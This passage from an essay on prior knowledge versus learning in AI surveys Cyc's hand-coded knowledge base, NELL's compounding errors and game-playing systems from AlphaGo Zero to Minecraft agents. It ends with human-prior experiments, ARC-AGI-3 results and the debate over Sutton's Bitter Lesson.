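*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains that staff looked for these facts by examining random pieces of text. One example is a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". A reader knows that the head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff member would generalize the first fact to "animals have heads", then add that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and shares it with no other animal. Nearly all of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so they allow exceptions such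 as two-headed calves.

Records with slots turned out to be too limited for statements about what one country believes another country wants, so the team moved to a formal logic. Lenat and Marcus show how the program reasons in it with the case of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To conclude that the person is smiling, Cyc needs six rules:

- A daughter is one's child.
- People love their children.
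- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.
- People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something.
- Happy people smile.

The program chains these together in about half a dozen steps, and can print the chain as its explanation.

### Forecasts and results

In 1985, the average article required dozens of new common-sense records. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the figure would settle at about one new record for every ten articles. This figure offered a way to measure "priming the pump", the idea that each addition should take less work as Cyc grew.

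In the 1989 editorial, Lenat reported that this was happening. Cyc had about half a million entries, and each new fact took less and less work to enter. He expected a tenfold increase by mid-1990 and another by the end of 1994, which would bring the total to about 50 million. He predicted that the crossover would come at roughly that point, and jokingly answered the question in the editorial's title with "September 1, 1994".

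By 1995, after a person-century of work, Cyc had about a million axioms. This count isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the team had switched to the logical language in between. The number of assertions is a poor measure of knowledge anyway. For example, staff would have needed about 100 million facts to record separately that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing. Instead they connected Cyc to the biological classification and added one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one contains the other.

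Lenat kept moving the forecast as the dates passed. The table combines his published articles with what he told journalists and audiences.

| Year | Size of Cyc | What Lenat said about the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Half a million entries | Crossover around the end of 1994 |
| 1995 | About 1 million axioms | High hopes for learning and reading within ten years |
| 2001 | About 1.5 million assertions | 100 million by 2007, with help from the public |
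| 2015 | About 15 million assertions | Pump 95 per cent primed |
| 2023 | Tens of millions of assertions | Language models might draft new entries |

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Lenat spoke of its "doneness" and said that most of what remained to be added belonged to specialities such as finance or oncology, so by his account the general seed was more or less complete. Seven years later, Lenat and Marcus wrote that staff still checked every axiom by hand before adding it to Cyc.

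*Obituary for Cyc*, Yuxi Liu's archival history of the project (discussed in Tsai 2025), puts the totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour was about two-thirds of the amount Turing had thought excessive. Lenat once estimated that working out, writing and testing a rule took about 80 minutes. At 2,000 hours a year, 2,000 person-years would be enough for only 3 million such rules. Most of the 30 million assertions must therefore have taken much less labour, either because they were simple facts or because software did part of the work.

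Hand-coding does seem to have become faster. Liu estimates that the number of assertions doubled about every six years, and that the cost of each fell from around $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. We might expect this if the knowledge already in Cyc made new knowledge somewhat easier to add. But the cost fell at about the time Cycorp, the company that took over the project in 1995, turned to commercial work, and it is easier to write down a bank's existing business rules than to work out what everybody knows about tables. Even with a sevenfold saving, Cyc was still far from adding knowledge without people.

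Cycorp stayed in business. At first about half its revenue came from government agencies, and later most of it came from companies. It built a terrorism database that ran from 2004 to 2008, and a system for the Cleveland Clinic that turned researchers' questions about heart patients into database queries. Lenat said in 2019 that the clinic's project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that about 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions were in its knowledge base before the project. If so, the general knowledge was useful, but the figure is Lenat's own and doesn't show how well an ordinary database system would have done. In both projects, users had to pick the correct reading of their question from a list of suggestions.

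### Why Cyc never learned for itself

One explanation is that Cyc still knew too little. Around 1990, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha estimated that a million assertions covered about 0.1 per cent of common sense and that the system would need 10 to 50 per cent. That meant 100 million to 500 million assertions, and Cyc never came close. If that estimate was right, Lenat was badly wrong in 2015 to say that 15 million were nearly enough. The economist Robin Hanson has also defended Lenat's bet on knowledge, but this explanation is very hard to test because nobody can say in advance how much knowledge is enough.

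Another possibility is that Cyc had the wrong kind of knowledge. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued this in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum. Smith agreed that intelligence takes a lot of knowledge, but thought they had jumped from this broad claim to an engineering plan without an adequate account of what knowledge is. They assumed that it consists mainly of explicit statements. Smith thought that much of it takes other forms. For example, a machine can store the sentence "the meeting starts now" without being able to get to the meeting. He also thought that a statement's meaning depends on the situation and on how someone uses it.

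Smith also argued that Cyc's symbols, like those in an encyclopedia, would have meaning only for the people who read them. For symbols to have meaning for a system itself, the system would need to take part in the world they describe.

Lenat's team addressed part of this criticism. By 1995, Cyc placed each assertion in one or more contexts, so that "you cannot see anything" could be true in total darkness without contradicting what is true in daylight. But this only added new explicit statements about when other statements apply.

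Smith's doubts about explicit statements have held up better than the demand that a system participate in the world. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics could not settle who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Language models now settle such cases routinely, after training mostly on text and without a hand-written rule about police. A system can store whatever knowledge this takes as numerical weights, and can acquire it without physically exploring the world.

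Logic also made Cyc's knowledge slow to use. The program originally had a general theorem prover, which could in principle work out the consequences of anything in the knowledge base. Lenat reported in 2023 that over a million queries in a row had reached this prover as a last resort and run out of time. The team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran faster. Cyc relied instead on specialised reasoners, which numbered 20 in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One looks up chains of locations that Cyc has worked out in advance, and another balances chemical equations.

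When Cyc was too slow at a new task, staff showed human experts its long chains of reasoning, asked how they avoided them, and often wrote a new reasoner based on the answers. This slowness is another example of the utility problem. PRODIGY and DreamCoder learned which parts of their knowledge to use, but Cyc's staff supplied much of this guidance by hand, so every new subject could require new methods as well as new facts.

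A third explanation is that Cyc had a lot of knowledge but no good way to learn from it. In 1994, Guha and Lenat reported that Cyc's grammar module could handle about 75 per cent of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. But in 2006 a Cycorp team tested a program that searched for new facts in English text and translated them into Cyc's language, and human reviewers judged only about half of the results correct. At that rate people have to check everything, and checking a doubtful sentence may take nearly as long as writing a good one. Discovery in the style of AM and Eurisko hardly advanced.

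This seems to be the most direct cause, though not an independent one. Lenat had argued that reading was hard because machines lacked common sense, so a system with plenty of common sense should have become good at reading. Either the system still had too little knowledge, or its knowledge was in a form that a reading program couldn't easily use.

Cyc's isolation made it hard to tell these explanations apart. In 2015 Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to the project's aims, noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Cycorp released a small part of the system as OpenCyc in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on other researchers partly because it was closed. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug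 Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, praises Cyc as a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for more than logic, but admits he never managed to use it. Isolation doesn't explain why a program fails to learn, but outside tests in the 1990s might have exposed the trouble with reading while the team could still change course.

### The defence of Cyc and what its failure shows

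Lenat and Marcus, who finished their paper a month before Lenat died, defend Cyc but don't claim that it was about to start learning for itself. They argue that a trustworthy system should be able to show every step of its reasoning and the source of every fact. They also argue that models trained on text lack knowledge that people never bother to write down. For example, ChatGPT gave them a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. That example is now weak evidence, since current models handle such questions easily, but the case for reasoning that people can audit doesn't depend on it.

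In the paper, Lenat and Marcus proposed having a language model translate English into Cyc's logic. When Lenat's team tried this with GPT-3, an early large language model, on a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the translation looked impressive at first but had the date touching the object. Lenat and Marcus thought that Cyc could repair such drafts, then check whether it could already prove or disprove them. In this scheme, a system with no hand-coded seed does the reading, which Lenat had once said would have to wait for the seed.

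Cyc's failure is good evidence against Lenat's timetable and against the hope that a few tens of millions of hand-written assertions will make a system start learning for itself. It is much weaker evidence on whether knowledge speeds learning. To test that, someone would have to give the same reading program a tenth of Cyc, then half, then all of it, and count the correct facts it added per hour at each stage. If the rate rose steeply, Lenat's third premise would look right even though Cyc as a whole had failed.

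One study provides limited evidence that the seed could help. In 2009 Samuel Sarjant, Catherine Legg and two colleagues used fairly simple methods to extract about 35,000 new concepts from Wikipedia and add them automatically to ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc for academics. They entered the new assertions one at a time, and Cyc rejected any that contradicted what it already contained. Human judges rated the results as highly accurate. The knowledge base therefore filtered what another program extracted from text, but Sarjant and colleagues didn't vary its size, so the study can't show how much each additional million assertions helped.

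The failure also does not refute the fourth premise, because the first knowledge can come from sources other than hand-coding. Two projects tried teaching and reading, starting with much less knowledge than Cyc.

### Teaching an electronic student

From about 2007, the American defence research agency DARPA funded a programme called Bootstrapped Learning, which aimed to build a general "electronic student" that people could teach instead of program. The lessons formed ladders, in which each lesson used concepts from the ones below it. A ladder for a surveillance aircraft, for example, might teach the student to tell whether a vehicle is moving, then to follow a moving vehicle, then to choose which of several to follow.

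The teacher could tell the student a rule, show it an example or correct its attempts. Separate teams built the student and wrote the lessons, which covered subjects that included unmanned aircraft and faults on a space station. DARPA also planned to test the student on subjects that its builders hadn't seen. Otherwise the builders could have put the answers into the program in advance, much as AM's critics suspected Lenat had done.

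This was Turing's child machine with a more detailed schedule of lessons. The sequence keeps each lesson at the edge of what the student already knows, as Winston's near misses did. Preparing a lesson can also take less work than writing a rule, because the teacher gives a few examples and the student works out the general case.

But people still had to divide each subject into rungs and decide their order, which takes much of the same expertise as writing the rules. The teacher and student also communicated in a formal language, so the student didn't have to understand ordinary English, but it couldn't use the many lessons that people have already written for each other. The programme's ladders were short and covered narrow subjects, so they don't show whether a student that had completed many of them would need less teaching on the next.

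### NELL and the growth of errors

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, learned directly from existing text. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010 and ran it day and night. Andrew Carlson and colleagues describe the design in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (2010). The group started NELL with 123 categories, such as cities and companies, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. They also gave it about 500 million web pages to read.

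NELL's basic method was a loop. Given a few cities, such as Paris and Boston, it looked for phrases that often appeared around their names, such as "mayor of". It used those phrases to find more cities, added the best-supported ones to its knowledge base, and then used the longer list of cities to find more phrases. Each round enlarged both lists, so in principle the process could continue on its own from a dozen examples.

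Errors compound in the same way. In the best-known case, NELL did well at identifying baked goods such as pies, breads and cakes until it accepted "Internet cookies". Because it had read sentences about people deleting their Internet cookies, it treated "I deleted my" as a phrase that introduces baked goods. It then concluded that computer files were probably baked goods too.

This can quickly spoil a knowledge base. Suppose each generation of beliefs comes entirely from the one before, that correct beliefs lead to correct ones 95 per cent of the time, and that wrong beliefs lead only to wrong ones. After ten generations about 60 per cent of the new beliefs are correct (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), and after fourteen fewer than half are. At 99 per cent, about 90 per cent would still be correct after ten generations. In a learner of this kind, small differences in accuracy at the start matter a great deal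 later.

Carlson and colleagues designed NELL to slow this process. They specified what kinds of things each relation connects and which categories exclude each other, so that nothing could be both a city and a company. NELL also combined several methods that tend to make different mistakes. One used phrases in sentences, another used lists and tables on web pages, and a third used features of words, such as capital letters and endings. NELL could add a belief to its knowledge base if one method assigned it very high confidence or if several methods proposed it.

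In its first 67 days, NELL went through the loop 66 times and added 242,453 beliefs, of which an estimated 74 per cent were correct. Accuracy fell steadily over the run.

| Rounds of the loop | Estimated share of new beliefs that were correct |
|---|---|
| 1–22 | 90 per cent |
| 23–44 | 71 per cent |
| 45–66 | 57 per cent |

Compounding errors are probably only part of the reason. NELL also found the easy cases first, and some categories have few members. Once it had listed every country, anything else it added was bound to be wrong. AM's later concepts declined in quality in a similar way, though its problem was useless ideas rather than false ones.

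In June 2010 the researchers began spending about five minutes a fortnight on each category and relation, correcting the most blatant mistakes. For the original 178 categories and relations, that comes to about 15 hours a fortnight, a tiny effort compared with Cyc. Correcting a fact helped far beyond that fact, because it also removed the source of later errors. By October, according to a *New York Times* report by Steve Lohr, NELL had about 390,000 facts with an estimated accuracy of 87 per cent. In later years it accumulated over 50 million candidate beliefs, but assigned high confidence to only about 2.8 million of them.

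NELL is a partial counterexample to Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that learning from text would first require a large hand-coded seed. It started with a couple of thousand examples and some rules about its categories, and it learned hundreds of thousands of facts by reading. But most of these facts were simple, such as that a certain name belongs to a city. NELL could learn them because many web pages repeat them in similar words. The same method could hardly have taught it that half a table isn't a table, because almost nobody writes that down.

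## Learning games from nothing, and with knowledge supplied

Games let researchers separate prior knowledge from learning more cleanly than Cyc or NELL could. Researchers can give one program a million human games and another only the rules, then train both on the same task. They can also stop people from using what they already know by disguising a game so that nothing in it looks familiar.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

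No program can learn from nothing. Tom Mitchell, who later led the NELL project, explained in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) why every learner needs an inductive bias.

Objects that are red or blue, round or square, and large or small come in eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting them into members and non-members of a group. After a learner with no bias has seen seven of the kinds correctly sorted, two rules still fit. They disagree about the eighth kind, so the learner can only guess. The same happens after any number of examples, because the rules that still fit split evenly on every kind the learner hasn't seen, so it can memorise the examples but not generalise from them.

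Now suppose the learner has a bias and assumes that the rule is a list of requirements, such as "red" or "red and round". It learns that a large red round object and a small red square one are both members. They share only their colour, so the rule is either "red" or "anything". If a large blue round object is not a member, the rule must be "red", and three examples have settled all eight cases. But if the true rule is "red *or* large", that blue object is a member, and the learner wrongly concludes that everything is a member. When it later meets a small blue non-member, no list of requirements fits all the examples.

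Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) expressed this trade-off statistically in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Apart from unpredictable noise, a learner's expected squared error is the square of its bias plus its variance. Bias here, in a narrower sense than Mitchell's, is the gap between the truth and the learner's average answer over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the answer changes from one training set to another. A strong assumption lowers variance by making the answer depend less on the data, but it adds bias if it is wrong.

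For example, a school wants to estimate the average mark on a new exam. The true average is 60, and the marks have a standard deviation of 20. One method ignores the new marks and assumes the average is still 64, as it was last year. Its squared error is 4² = 16, all from bias. Another method assumes nothing and averages the marks of n pupils picked at random. Its expected squared error is 20²/n, all from variance, which is 100 with four pupils, 16 with 25 and 1 with 400. The slightly wrong assumption therefore gives a better estimate until the sample reaches 25 pupils.

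Geman and colleagues concluded that flexible neural networks would need far too many examples to learn difficult perceptual tasks, and that designers would have to build in the important structure. They underestimated how many examples would become available. Belkin and colleagues (2019) also found that the error on new cases can fall again once a network is large enough to fit all its training data, which is unexpected on the usual view that variance grows with size. But Mitchell's argument still applies to these networks, because many settings of a large network fit the same data and the training method has to favour some of them.

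### Go from random play

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had begun by imitating the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

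AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to steer them towards promising moves. This search usually finds a better move than the network would pick alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results of the games. The improved network then guides later searches, which find better moves again.

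In its first full run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games, none of them played by humans. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which took months to train, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and became much stronger than the first. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so even the short run took about 27 lifetimes of Go.

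DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders, which are long runs of forced moves across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

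Self-play avoids the problem of sparse reward because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. A random player would lose every game to Lee and learn almost nothing from the results. Against another random player it wins about half the time, so each result carries close to one bit of information, and this remains true as both sides improve. The search adds much richer feedback by giving the network a target for every move.

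However, self-play teaches a program only about situations that arise in its own games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong program that learned from self-play. The opponent won over 97 per cent of its games, mostly by getting KataGo to lose large ring-shaped groups of stones. It otherwise played poorly. Strong human players could use the same method without a computer.

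DeepMind also supplied AlphaGo Zero with some knowledge. The program had the exact rules of Go, which it used to look ahead and to score finished games. Its network treated the board as a 19-by-19 image and looked for the same patterns everywhere on it. People had designed the search and built into the training the assumption that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. In DeepMind's tests, a newer network design with shortcuts between layers raised the program's strength by over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of that size means winning about 97 per cent of games.

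Later programs give some idea of how much this knowledge helps. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2020, looked ahead using a model it had learned instead of the rules, and still played Go as well as AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero. It used the real game only to get the legal moves in the current position and the final result. David Wu (2019), KataGo's creator, reported a fiftyfold reduction in computation over comparable programs. Much of the reduction came from general improvements in method, and a smaller part came from knowledge of Go, such as marking ladders on the board for the network. In Go, then, extra knowledge reduces the computation needed for learning, but learning can start without it.

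### StarCraft and the use of human games

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build bases and armies, and see only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe DeepMind's program AlphaStar in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate that a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with a few hundred in Go. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

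AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games, which alone made it better than 84 per cent of players. It then improved through reinforcement learning against a league of other agents. This stage still used human games, penalising AlphaStar for straying too far from human-like play and often rewarding it for following the order in which a human player had produced buildings and units.

DeepMind measured how much the human games helped in a smaller experiment, with one map and one match-up. Agents that used human data in all these ways reached an Elo rating of about 1,540, while agents that used none reached about 150. A gap that large implies that the weaker agent would win about one game in 3,000.

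The agents trained without human data also had evenly matched opponents, so self-play isn't always enough. Many StarCraft strategies work only after thousands of correct steps. For example, an agent that has learned to fight well with ground troops has to save up resources, put up the right buildings in order and then learn to fly before it can use aircraft well. It loses games with every clumsy attempt, so training makes it return to ground troops. If its opponent is a copy of itself with the same habit, it can keep winning half its games without ever learning when aircraft are useful.

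DeepMind limited how long the agents trained, so the experiment doesn't rule out a program learning StarCraft from scratch. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a similarly complex team game, without imitating human games. It played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months. But its designers supplied human knowledge of what leads to winning, by rewarding many smaller achievements as well as wins and by writing scripts that decided which items to buy.

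### Minecraft with and without human players

Minecraft is a harder test in one respect, because the usual task of finding a diamond has no opponent to provide easy games at the start. A player begins with nothing, punches trees for wood, and turns the wood into planks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron for the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds.

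The agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) used the same mouse and keyboard controls as a human player and took 20 actions a second. Getting one piece of wood takes 60 attack actions in a row, even when the player is already facing a tree. An agent that attacks with probability one half at each step has one chance in 2⁶⁰ of doing this on a given try. At 20 actions a second, it would need over three billion years on average to succeed.

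Baker and colleagues, who worked mostly at OpenAI, supplied the missing knowledge from videos of people playing. Online videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged every key and mouse movement. They trained a network on these recordings to work out each action from the frames before and after it. It got 90.6 per cent of key presses right. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a second network to imitate the labelled play. They estimated that about $2,000 worth of recordings would have been enough to train the first network.

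The imitator could chop down trees and sometimes built crafting tables, averaging 0.19 an hour compared with 5.44 for skilled players. Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, with a reward for each item along the way. They compared three starting points over about 1.3 million ten-minute games.

| Starting point | How far the agent got |
|---|---|
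| Random network | A few sticks from breaking leaves, and no reliable supply of wood |
| Imitation of all the videos | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| The same, plus extra imitation of the early game | Diamonds in almost 20 per cent of games, and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent |

Skilled people with the same goal and time limit found diamonds in 15 per cent of games and made the pickaxe in 12 per cent. The second agent's failure resembles the beginner's with the circuit parts. The agent had seen videos of people smelting iron, but it was so unlikely to try this itself that it never got a reward to learn from.

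The third agent also depended on a rule that kept its behavior close to the original imitator's during reinforcement learning. Without this rule, it learned to chop wood and craft planks but lost skills from the videos that it would need later, because it had not yet reached the point where they would earn a reward.

DreamerV3, an algorithm by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, later found diamonds without learning from human play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes it as the first algorithm to do so from scratch, and reports that it handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The algorithm uses its experience to train a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next and what reward will follow. It then practises on the model's predictions, which gives it many imagined attempts for each real one. The revised version of the paper, published in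 *Nature* in 2025, reports that every run found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, though in only a small share of games.

DreamerV3 and VPT played different versions of the task, so this result does not refute the lesson of VPT. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 single commands for crafting instead of making it move a mouse through menus. They also made blocks break much faster, because a learner that acts partly at random can hardly hold down a button for hundreds of steps. These changes removed the 2⁶⁰ barrier. DreamerV3 also earned a reward for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond. VPT's random network was offered similar rewards but earned almost none, because the first lay beyond the barrier. DreamerV3 shows that an agent can do without human examples if it can reach its first successes by chance, and in this case people had changed the game to make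 that possible. Nobody has measured how much of its success came from the easier controls and how much from the world model.

A later system combined the two approaches. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned a world model of Minecraft from recorded human play and practised inside it. The researchers also trained agents to imitate people, starting from either the world model's representations or those of Gemma 3, a general model that Google had trained with far more data and computation. The world model's representations worked better, so knowledge of Minecraft was more useful here than a larger amount of general knowledge.

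### Taking knowledge away from people

People usually learn a new video game in minutes, while programs that learn from scratch need millions of actions. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much of this difference comes from what people already know. They made a small game in which a figure has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly.

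Dubey and colleagues then changed the game's appearance in several ways while keeping its structure and shortest solution the same. In other versions they changed how the controls, ladders or gravity worked. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways | About 3 minutes |
| Arrow keys reversed | About 3 minutes |
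| Ladders need a special sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading objects, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 minutes |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 minutes |
| Dummy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues hidden at once | 20 minutes |

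Knowing what a key is for saved people some time, but more general knowledge saved more. People did worst when they couldn't tell where the objects were, or couldn't assume that similar-looking objects behave alike. Infants acquire a basic notion of objects within months, long before they learn about keys and ladders. General knowledge like this is very hard to write down, and Cyc's staff spent much of their time on similar knowledge.

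The cues helped mainly by showing people what to try. Nearly everyone in the original game went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first. With all the cues hidden, players died about 40 times on average and moved around almost at random. Because so many gave up, Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay, and the 20-minute average may be too low.

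To check whether the disguised games might simply have been harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement-learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game, since the full one was too hard for it. The agent needed about 4 million actions, while people needed about 3,000. Hiding the meaning of the objects, their positions or the platforms made no significant difference to how long the agent took. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked similar. Dubey and colleagues suspect that its convolutional network was responsible, because such networks apply the same pattern detectors across the whole image and so build in the human assumption that similar things look similar.

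Even the 20-minute players already knew what the arrow keys do, that things fall, and that games have goals. When the researchers made a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found it extremely hard themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Prior knowledge can also stop people exploring. In another of the group's games, a robot stands near a princess and there are hidden rewards. Thirty people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

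### Games without instructions

The most direct current comparison between people and AI models on unfamiliar games is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the games assume that the player knows simple geometry and simple physics, such as gravity, and understands that objects persist and collide and that some things pursue goals. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also made blind search ineffective by rejecting any level that a player acting at random could beat more than once in 10,000 tries.

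The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 members of the public. The foundation calls the games 100 per cent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42 per cent. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it is a higher standard than a typical player would meet.

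Models went from almost nothing to the human baseline in half a year.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 per cent | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 per cent | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 per cent | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 per cent | – |
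| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 per cent | 100 per cent |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its earlier reasoning kept, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and used about half as many on average. This took a lot of computation. The 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people around $13 for each game they attempted.

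The gap between the last two columns comes from a difference in memory. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from keeping its reasoning and compressing long histories. A model that forgets a rule it has worked out has to learn it again, so some of the low early scores reflect forgetting rather than slow learning.

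Others reflect trouble with seeing. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the games as short strings of text and tried them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March. On the text versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. The comparison is rough because some of the puzzles are spatial and text could only approximate them.

These models use prior knowledge when they learn the games. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and compared them with the written reasoning of language models. People compared something in the game to something outside it in about 26 per cent of successful games, and models did so in about 22 per cent. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea. One model recognised a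 game as a form of peg solitaire. People identified 4 per cent of the rules before seeing them operate, and models identified 7 to 11 per cent. Both had to see the other rules operate first, but they had some idea of what to look for.

Some of the models' knowledge may come from practice on very similar games. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. On a game built from common elements, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than its predecessor. The model seems to have good knowledge of one kind of puzzle, though these results don't show what Anthropic trained it on.

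A learner without such knowledge did much worse, although the comparison is indirect. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best system in an earlier preview of ARC-AGI-3 was a small network that used reinforcement learning and scored 12.58 per cent on a different selection of games. It beat the language models of its time but scored far below later ones.

### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

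Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks researchers put too much of their own knowledge into machines. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The essay describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first build in what they know about the subject. This is satisfying and helps for a while, but then progress levels off. Eventually someone overtakes them with a general method, either search or learning, that gets better as computers get cheaper.

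Cyc fits this pattern well, although the essay doesn't discuss it. Sutton and Lenat agreed that minds contain an enormous amount of knowledge, but Lenat wanted people to write it down. Sutton thinks it is too complex for that, and that researchers should build only the methods for discovering it. He and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, have since argued that future systems should learn mainly from their own experience.

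Several critics have said that the successful programs contained more human knowledge than Sutton allowed. Gary Marcus had already argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that people designed AlphaGo Zero's tree search and its treatment of the board, and that the program did not learn either from data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), pointing out that convolutional networks recognise an object anywhere in an image because people designed them to, and that people also have to collect and label the data.

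The critics are right, and Sutton's essay lists convolution among the few assumptions that modern networks use. But the amount of built-in knowledge matters. The rules of Go fit on a page, and AlphaGo Zero's other assumptions would fit on a few more, whereas Cyc's staff wrote tens of millions of assertions. MuZero also learned some of what Marcus counted as built in. The critics have shown that a learning system needs some built-in assumptions, which Mitchell had already proved, but they haven't shown that it needs many.

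In *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Max Welling started from the trade-off between bias and variance. A learner with enough data needs few assumptions from people, but human knowledge has to fill the gap when data is scarce. Go is a special case because its rules are also a perfect simulator, which can generate as many correctly scored games as the available computing power allows. The rules of Go can therefore replace a large collection of expert games, while a short list of medical facts can't generate the patient data a learner would need.

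### When computation can replace prior knowledge

Computation replaced human examples in Go because games could be played quickly and scored automatically by the rules, and because even a random player won half its games against a copy of itself. Slower games would have ruled this out. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been an experiment lasting a day, 1,000 laboratories working in parallel would have needed more than 13 years.

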